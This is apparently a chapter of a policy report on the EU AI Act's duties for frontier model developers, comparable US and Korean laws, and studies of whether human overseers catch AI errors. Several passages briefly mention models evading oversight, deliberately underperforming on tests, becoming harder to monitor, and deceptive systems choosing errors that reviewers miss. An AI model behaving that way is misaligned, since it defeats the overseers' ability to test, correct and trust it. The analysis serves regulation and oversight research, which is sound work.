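Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act give the company that trained a model duties that depend on what the model can do. That company is much easier to find than an employer that turns a general assistant built on the model into a recruitment tool, which may go unnoticed for years. The company's duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The human-oversight duties for listed uses start in December 2027.

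### Crossing the line

The tier covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

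Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, while a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. The threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

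A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model's particular characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

When the Commission itself designates a model, it applies the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. These include the model's size, training data, computing power, types of input and output, and number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. Another criterion covers test results, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. The European Commission says in its answers to questions about AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Since the criterion concerns evaluations of the model, "autonomy"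 here seems to mean how much the model can do alone, not how much a customer lets it do. That meaning is closer to capability, as in the UN's draft definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on what the weapon can do.

Under Article 51, the developer of a frontier model has this tier's extra duties whichever product uses the model, while the developer of a tiny model has none of them. Article 14 differs because swapping the frontier model for a tiny one changed nothing for the four products discussed earlier, from the holiday planner to the coding agent.

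### A shop at three in the morning

Paragraph 1 of Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

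Suppose the coding agent starts deleting a shop's order records. If Articles 14 and 26 covered the agent, its provider would have had to make it possible to stop, and the shop would have had to assign a competent person to oversee it. Under Article 55, the developer must have tested the model beforehand and may have to report the damage afterwards, but the article doesn't require anyone to watch a particular use or have the power to halt it. The agent may well have a stop button because customers want one, but Article 55 leaves that decision to the product's designer and the shop.

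There is a good case for placing the duty on the developer. Suppose the fault occurs in one of every 100,000 sessions, customers run five million sessions a day, and this shop runs twenty. The shop would see the fault about once in fourteen years, so its overseer would have almost no chance to learn to recognise it. Across all customers it would occur fifty times a day, and one repair to the model would prevent it everywhere.

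Testing before release might not find the fault either, because a trial of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing one this rare. The developer is most likely to discover it by collecting reports from many customers, but by then some of them will have lost records that only a person at their own shop could have saved.

### Human oversight as a risk factor

The duties in Article 55 are brief, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out a detailed way to meet them. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard, once one exists, must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

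The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The stop button in Article 14 addresses a similar danger, but for one system in one use.

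The Code treats human oversight mainly as something to assess. An appendix lists "level of human oversight" as a possible source of systemic risk, along with the model's access to tools, its number of users and its ability to evade oversight. If customers begin to leave agents running overnight unsupervised, the developer should treat this as a reason to think the risk has risen. The developer must explain its assumptions about use in a report to the AI Office, and the Code gives a material change in use as an example of when to update that report. The developer could respond by requiring customers to supervise the agents, but the Code largely leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer.

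Unlike Article 14, the Code makes duties stricter as models become more capable. For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do and describe the safeguards it will need at each tier. At least one tier must be beyond its current model, and the signatory must estimate when it expects to pass the highest tier it has reached. It can skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one it has already assessed. But each company writes its own tiers, so two developers could place equally dangerous models in different ones.

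Under the Code, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first act, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or recalling the model. Baum and Laux might call the release decision a gate, since no customer gets the model without it, but the decision applies to the whole model and may cover billions of later conversations. The people who evaluate the risks for this decision get far more time than the recruiter with 63 seconds per applicant, because the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks.

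### Names on the organisation chart

Commitment 8 of the Code deals with who inside the company is responsible. It divides the work into four roles, and a company that fills them as follows satisfies this part of the Code:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run the risky business, such as the head of research, own the risks and manage the response to incidents.
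- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and has no responsibility for research or products.
- An internal auditor or similar person, with outside help as appropriate, checks whether the arrangements are adequate and informs the board.

The company must give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This is more specific than the "necessary support" required by Article 26 for a human overseer, and it comes closer to the tracing condition from the weapons debate because it gives the same people both knowledge and responsibility. The European Commission's publications office says in its summary of the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that the division of roles is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying, and that the report offers a checklist for it.

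None of these people deals with the individuals a model affects, such as rejected job applicants. A chief risk officer answers for the model as a whole and cannot hear an objection to a single decision. The arrangement therefore helps to catch errors and keep someone accountable, but it does little for the dignity of the person affected. The executives responsible for the risk also profit from the product, so the Code calls for a separate executive to oversee them, though they all work for the same company.

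### Thirty-six officials

Until August 2026, the AI Office could examine a frontier model only if its developer agreed. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, and a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

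The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100 people and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission has since created confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations.

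The Commission took its first formal step in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In November it contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again, after their models had been involved in several security incidents. According to a report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

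The Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Code's examples of what a developer should tell the AI Office already include a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, becoming less legible to humans. Monitoring may be the most important of the November questions, because a developer that can't follow what its model is doing will find it harder to test the model, detect incidents and judge whether the risks are acceptable. All the duties that depend on testing would then become less reliable.

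Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want officials to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The criticism is fair, because each developer counts its own computing operations, writes its own risk tiers and decides for itself whether the result is acceptable. The new powers allow the Commission to check such claims, but 36 people can check only a few at a time.

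The amendment of July 2026 left Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged but made the AI Office the supervisor of most systems that a developer builds on its own model. For these systems, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. National authorities still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure and many systems supplied by banks or the police.

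From December 2027, the AI Office, which reads developers' reports on their models, will also check whether a developer's own recruitment product meets Article 14. It will not normally check whether an employer that uses the product has assigned enough recruiters, because national authorities still supervise outside customers. The amendment requires adequate resources for the AI Office but does not give a figure.

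### Sacramento, Albany and Seoul

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Their developers must publish information about each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

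SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the shop's missing orders would fall far below the threshold. Like Article 55, the law does not require a person to supervise any particular use.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators passed that June would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. Its duties are scheduled to start on 1 January 2027. Both state laws could face a federal challenge, because an executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

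A company can prepare for the European and Californian rules together. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, draws mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53 and developers' existing safety policies.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines the two approaches. Its "high-impact" tier covers listed uses such as hiring, loan screening and medical care, and requires human management and supervision. A separate provision covers systems that exceed a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, and meet other criteria. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the systems' lives and be able to respond to safety incidents. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

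| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Person overseeing a particular use? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; some duties only for large companies | Published risk framework, incident reports | No | In force |
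| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar, with faster incident reports | No | Starts January 2027 |
| South Korea, compute tier | 10^26 operations and other criteria | Risk management, incident response | No | In force, fines suspended at first |
| South Korea, high-impact tier | Listed uses | Risk management, explanations, human supervision | Yes | In force, fines suspended at first |

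Korean law regulates AI by both capability and use, but it ties the human supervision requirement to use. If a Korean bank replaces a small credit model with one above the capability threshold, a second set of duties applies, mostly to the developer, but the bank's duty to supervise lending decisions stays the same.

### What compute measures

All four jurisdictions use computing power because it is practical. A developer knows roughly how many operations training will take before it begins, but cannot test the model until it exists. Officials can check the number against hardware and electricity records. A capable model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which the Code tells evaluators to guard against, but it cannot reduce the number of operations used to train it.

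The EU's legislators expected the measure to become outdated. In the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, they described 10^25 as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks. Article 51 requires the Commission to make these changes when necessary. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that undermine the threshold. The first is efficiency. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 needs only about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold. The second is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, giving it much of the large model's skill with relatively little compute.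 New York's bill of June 2025 counted some distilled models as frontier models for this reason. The third is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. This can add a lot of ability with relatively few operations. A model can also do better by spending longer on each answer, which uses no training compute.

The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter, by contrast, objected that the threshold would cover too many models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly, or consider other measures such as capability.

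Both complaints can be right. The best models use more and more compute, so a fixed threshold comes to cover many models that are no longer among the most advanced. It also misses models that can do everything a frontier model could do in 2024, because more efficient training lets them reach that level with less compute. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would address the first problem but make the second worse.

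Which error is worse depends on what the tier is for. The Act compares a model with the most advanced models of the time, so a model could leave the tier while remaining just as able to help with a cyberattack. That is acceptable if defences have improved, for instance because companies have fixed the weaknesses the model could find. It is much less acceptable for biological weapons, because defences against them improve slowly. A fixed test of dangerous abilities would suit those risks better, and the Commission can already move towards this by adding benchmarks or designating models below the threshold.

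Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not show where a human overseer is needed, because each customer chooses how much autonomy to give the model.

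## Do human overseers catch errors?

An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or overturning a correct one. Researchers have found many cases of both in experiments, although some ways of combining people and machines work well.

### Better than a person, worse than the best

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI help did better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Some experiments also tested the AI on its own. In those, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. (AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.)

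*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier analysis by the same team, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found that combining the two brought a gain of 0.64 over people alone, but a loss of 0.23 against the better of the person or the AI alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern seems to hold for generative AI too.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials of doctors using AI. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A 2026 trial tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. But the doctors and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

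A law that requires oversight adds a person to a machine. Comparing the pair with an unaided person shows whether the machine is useful, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a large gain even if the overseer contributed nothing. It is more relevant to compare the pair with the person or the machine alone, whichever does better. But a loss on that measure doesn't always mean the overseer made the machine's decisions worse, because in some experiments the person was the better performer. For choices between fixed options, such as inviting or rejecting an applicant, the 2024 analysis found a loss of 0.27. In over 95% of all the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments varied too much for these averages to be a good guide to any particular workplace.

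### Planted errors

An average over all cases can hide what happens when the machine is wrong, so some researchers insert mistakes on purpose.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

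That gap is an average over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those three was about twice as large. The physicians would still have scored roughly 60% on them, so they did not simply copy the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. We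 imagined earlier that a loan clerk caught 60% of the software's errors, and that assumption looks generous by comparison. But the AI product in the experiment did not exist, and readers in a hospital would probably see fewer wrong suggestions.

Overseers can also change correct results to wrong ones. RSNA, a society of radiologists, describes an experiment by Chien-Ming Huang and colleagues in which physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was right and pointed to the relevant part of the image, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time, so they erred in about 7% of these cases despite correct advice. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time. If those rates held in practice, the physicians would be more accurate than the AI only if it erred in more than about 23% of cases. With a more general kind of explanation, the threshold would be about 36%.

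In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI help. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians less accurate overall, because the figure leaves out the errors that the AI prevented. For example, if they had made 130 errors without help, and the AI had prevented 75 of these but caused 45 new ones, the total would have fallen to 100, with automation bias accounting for 45% of it.

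Overseers can also be tempted to leave errors alone when correcting them is inconvenient, as the recruiter in the earlier example was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

### Advice that discriminates

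*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found a different problem. In the study, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of applicants for jobs or loans and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

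About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women on average. The fair AI removed that preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men.

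The professionals did not rely much on either system, so blind trust doesn't explain the result. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice. They also found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

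The experiment did not reward fairness, so it mostly tested whether people would correct a bias they already knew about, to their own disadvantage. Many employers probably create the same incentive. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Radiologists can also be reluctant to use good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, which concerns awareness of automation bias, addresses only the opposite mistake of relying too much on AI. Training that only warned overseers against trusting the machine could make some of them perform worse.

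### What an override rate can show

Officials who use such systems daily seldom depart from the output. Clerks in Polish job centres could change the category that a profiling system gave an unemployed person, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Catalan prison staff disagreed with about 3% of RisCanvi's estimates of a prisoner's risk of reoffending. In about 95% of cases, Spanish police kept the risk level that VioGén assigned to women who reported domestic violence.

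A low override rate can occur because officials approve almost everything or because the system is usually right and officials correct most of its mistakes, though critics often cite it as proof of the first. The rate sets an upper limit on the number of mistakes corrected. If Polish clerks changed 100 of 10,000 profiles, they corrected at most 100 mistakes. That might be all of them if the system made 100 mistakes, but it is at most 5% if the system made 2,000. A low rate therefore shows that oversight failed only when there is also evidence that the system was often wrong, as there was for MIDAS, Michigan's fraud detection system.

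Frequent overrides do not prove that oversight works either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most participants would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. A participant who never overrode the generic AI would have looked negligent and favoured men more than colleagues did, but would probably have picked better performers. Whether that is good oversight depends on whether the overseer's job was to find the best applicants or to prevent discrimination.

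To tell whether oversight works, an employer or inspector needs to know what share of wrong outputs overseers correct and what share of right outputs they make wrong. Measuring either requires knowing the right answers, which can come from deliberately planted errors or from later events. Later events often don't help in lending or hiring. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

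### Fewer readers, more cancers found

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

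Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, without producing more false alarms. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not materially worse by this measure. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work.

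The trial is not direct evidence that radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, because it had no group screened by AI alone and the published results do not show how often radiologists corrected the AI. It does show that the number of human checks is a poor measure of safety, because many women were screened by one radiologist instead of two and the screening still found more cancers.

Some successful arrangements divide the work between the person and the AI. In the Swedish trial, the AI directed the radiologists' attention and flagged things to look at, while the radiologists made the diagnosis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding is exploratory and does not prove cause and effect. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and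 their average gain was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Expertise does not fully protect against the bias, though, since the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were reading mammograms, which is part of their normal work.

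### Green's argument

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that governments have relied on human oversight without checking that it works. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some, such as the GDPR, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition.

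Governments want the accuracy and consistency that algorithms promise, but fear their errors and their inability to respond to individual circumstances. According to Green, human oversight appears to resolve this conflict, because an agency may use an algorithm as long as a person can correct it. This works only if people can reliably correct the algorithm, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests they cannot.

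Officials who believe that a human will catch an algorithm's errors may also approve one that they would otherwise have rejected. The oversight policy then legitimizes a flawed system without making it safe. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to prevent the harm.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this shifting of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The recruiter who has 63 seconds per file and signs every rejection is in this position. Elish developed the idea, which is close to Elish and Hwang's "liability sponge", from well-known accidents involving automated systems and from press coverage of them.

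Green's conclusion about people's abilities is somewhat too sweeping. Overseers in the experiments caught some errors, and if an agency would use a system anyway, an employee who corrects a quarter of its mistakes and changes few correct decisions is better than nobody. But suppose a fraud system wrongly accuses 1,000 people a year, and its reviewers clear 250 of them. If the agency bought the system only because having reviewers reassured it, the other 750 people would have been better off with neither the system nor the reviewers. So the argument depends on what the agency would have done if it could not have promised oversight, which is hard to establish in any particular case.

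Green would let governments keep using algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, does not suit the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human overseer. The agency would also need evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then have to publish its reasons, and could not use the algorithm until they had passed a democratic review.

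This proposal still makes sense even if Green is too pessimistic about overseers, because good oversight would pass the test. The Swedish trial is the sort of evidence it calls for, but the first women joined in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026. That is far too slow for a local government that wants to sort benefit claims. A smaller test with planted errors would be quicker, and the Pakistani trial took only eight weeks and involved 44 physicians. Public approval is the weaker half of the proposal, since voters may well approve a harsh system aimed at people they dislike. Green's proposed ban on systems that violate fundamental rights would help if it were enforced.

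### Can better training and design fix it?

Defenders of human oversight reply that the experiments test people with little preparation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the studies behind the 2024 analysis and argues that researchers have neglected how people learn and so underestimated what people and AI can achieve together. Overseers can hardly improve if they never find out which of their decisions were wrong, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack of feedback.

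The evidence on training is mixed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among more senior radiology residents than among junior ones. But only about 20 residents took part, and the senior ones had years more medical training, which an employer cannot reproduce with a course on AI. The Pakistani physicians had taken such a course and still followed bad advice. That trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

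Better interfaces could make checking easier. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's typical mistakes, much as the recruiter did under the selective scheme. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether these changes would help overseers catch more errors, but a bored overseer is unlikely to catch many. In a hiring experiment, *Check the box!* (2023), how thoroughly people verified a tool's output affected the quality of their decisions.

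Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch AI errors. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but Huang's physicians trusted advice more quickly when it pointed to part of the image, whether or not the advice was right. Another approach is to hide doubtful outputs so that the person has to decide alone. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that this could make people with AI more accurate than people alone. It helped most when the person was better than the AI, but showing every output gave better results when the AI was better.

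Another reply is that a hearing matters for the applicant's dignity even if it corrects no errors, a benefit the experiments do not measure. Green accepts that some ethical judgements about individuals need a human.

Hearings may also improve accuracy more than the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests, because the professionals saw only the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used and had nothing to add except their opinion. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did improve when they received contextual information that the AI lacked. An applicant who can explain a gap in their CV provides such information. But a person who meets the applicant also learns their gender and probably their nationality, and the professionals in Italy and Germany tended to prefer their own compatriots. An employer that offers hearings would need to check those decisions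 for bias too.

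## Does human checking get weaker as systems get more capable?

A person who reads a system's outputs one by one usually adds less as the system improves, and can cause more errors than they correct. This happens because reviewers pay less attention as errors become rarer, output grows faster than the time available to review it, the work goes beyond the reviewer's expertise, and actions finish before anyone can step in. Capable systems can also provide better checks, but only for some tasks.

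### The break-even point

The loan clerk imagined earlier did more harm than good once the software improved, and a simple formula gives the point at which this happens for any reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct results. If the system gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer corrects 600 and wrongly overturns 180 of the 9,000 correct ones, which cuts the errors from 1,000 to 580. If a better system gets only 50 of 10,000 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 30 and wrongly overturns 199, which raises the errors from 50 to 219.

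Whether the reviewer helps depends on the system's error rate e, the share c of errors that the reviewer catches, and the share f of correct results that the reviewer overturns. For any one decision, the chance that the reviewer corrects an error is e × c, and the chance that they create one is (1 − e) × f. The two are equal when e = f/(c + f), which here is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. When the system's error rate is below that, the reviewer creates more errors than they correct. To improve on the system that errs 0.5% of the time, a reviewer who still caught 60% of errors would have to overturn fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 correct results.

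Real reviewers can be much less precise. For *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had overridden every rating they disagreed with, the break-even error rate would have been 18.5%. (In practice they seldom changed their own ratings, even when they had spotted a problem.)

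In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that got steadily worse. While the AI was right 90% of the time, the participants were right 81% of the time. When its accuracy fell to 60%, 50% and finally zero, they did better than the AI, though worse than participants judging without it. This fits the formula, since the same people lowered accuracy when the AI worked well and raised it when the AI worked badly.

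The formula treats c and f as fixed, but people adjust to the machine. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but not as much as its reliability warrants. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), for example, an accurate lie-detection model scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People guided by it scored 0.76, far better than people guided by a poor model but well below the accurate model's own score.

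If the reviewer intervenes less and both rates halve, to 30% and 1%, the break-even point stays at 3.2%, but the reviewer does less harm, leaving about 135 errors in the better system's work instead of 219. A reviewer who approves everything leaves 50, so by this calculation a very accurate system's work ends up with the fewest errors when the reviewer changes nothing.

### What the sum omits

Like the loan example, this calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the break-even point becomes f/(10c + f), or about 0.33%, and the reviewer of the better system is worth having. Without the reviewer, 50 errors do 500 units of harm. With the reviewer, 20 missed errors and 199 wrong overrides do 399 units of harm.

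Rare disasters can have an even larger effect. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is a disaster as bad as 10,000 ordinary errors. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected harm from disasters equals 1,000 ordinary errors. A reviewer who stops 60% of disasters prevents the equivalent of 600 ordinary errors, which outweighs the 169 they add. But the 60% figure may not hold, because the reviewer almost never sees a disaster.

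The sum also treats errors as accidental. Someone who wants a bad result to pass will prefer one that the reviewer is likely to miss, and so would a system that had learned to deceive. A catch rate measured on accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers will catch deliberate ones. Whatever the sum shows, the applicant still has a claim to be heard.

### When errors become rare

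People searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it among radiologists and airport security staff.

Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes when only a tenth of the displays contained one. The students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. But in a second experiment with two possible letters, the benefit was greater for whichever letter appeared more often in the added displays. This limits what an employer can expect from planted errors of the kind AESIA recommends. The employer can plant only mistakes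 it has thought of, and an improved system may stop making those and start making others.

The catch rate can be very low. Coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness may explain some of that decline, and the testers had less to lose than they would with their own code. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, a reviewer who stopped 13.6% of the disasters in the earlier example would prevent harm equal to 136 ordinary errors, which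 is no longer enough to offset the 169 they add.

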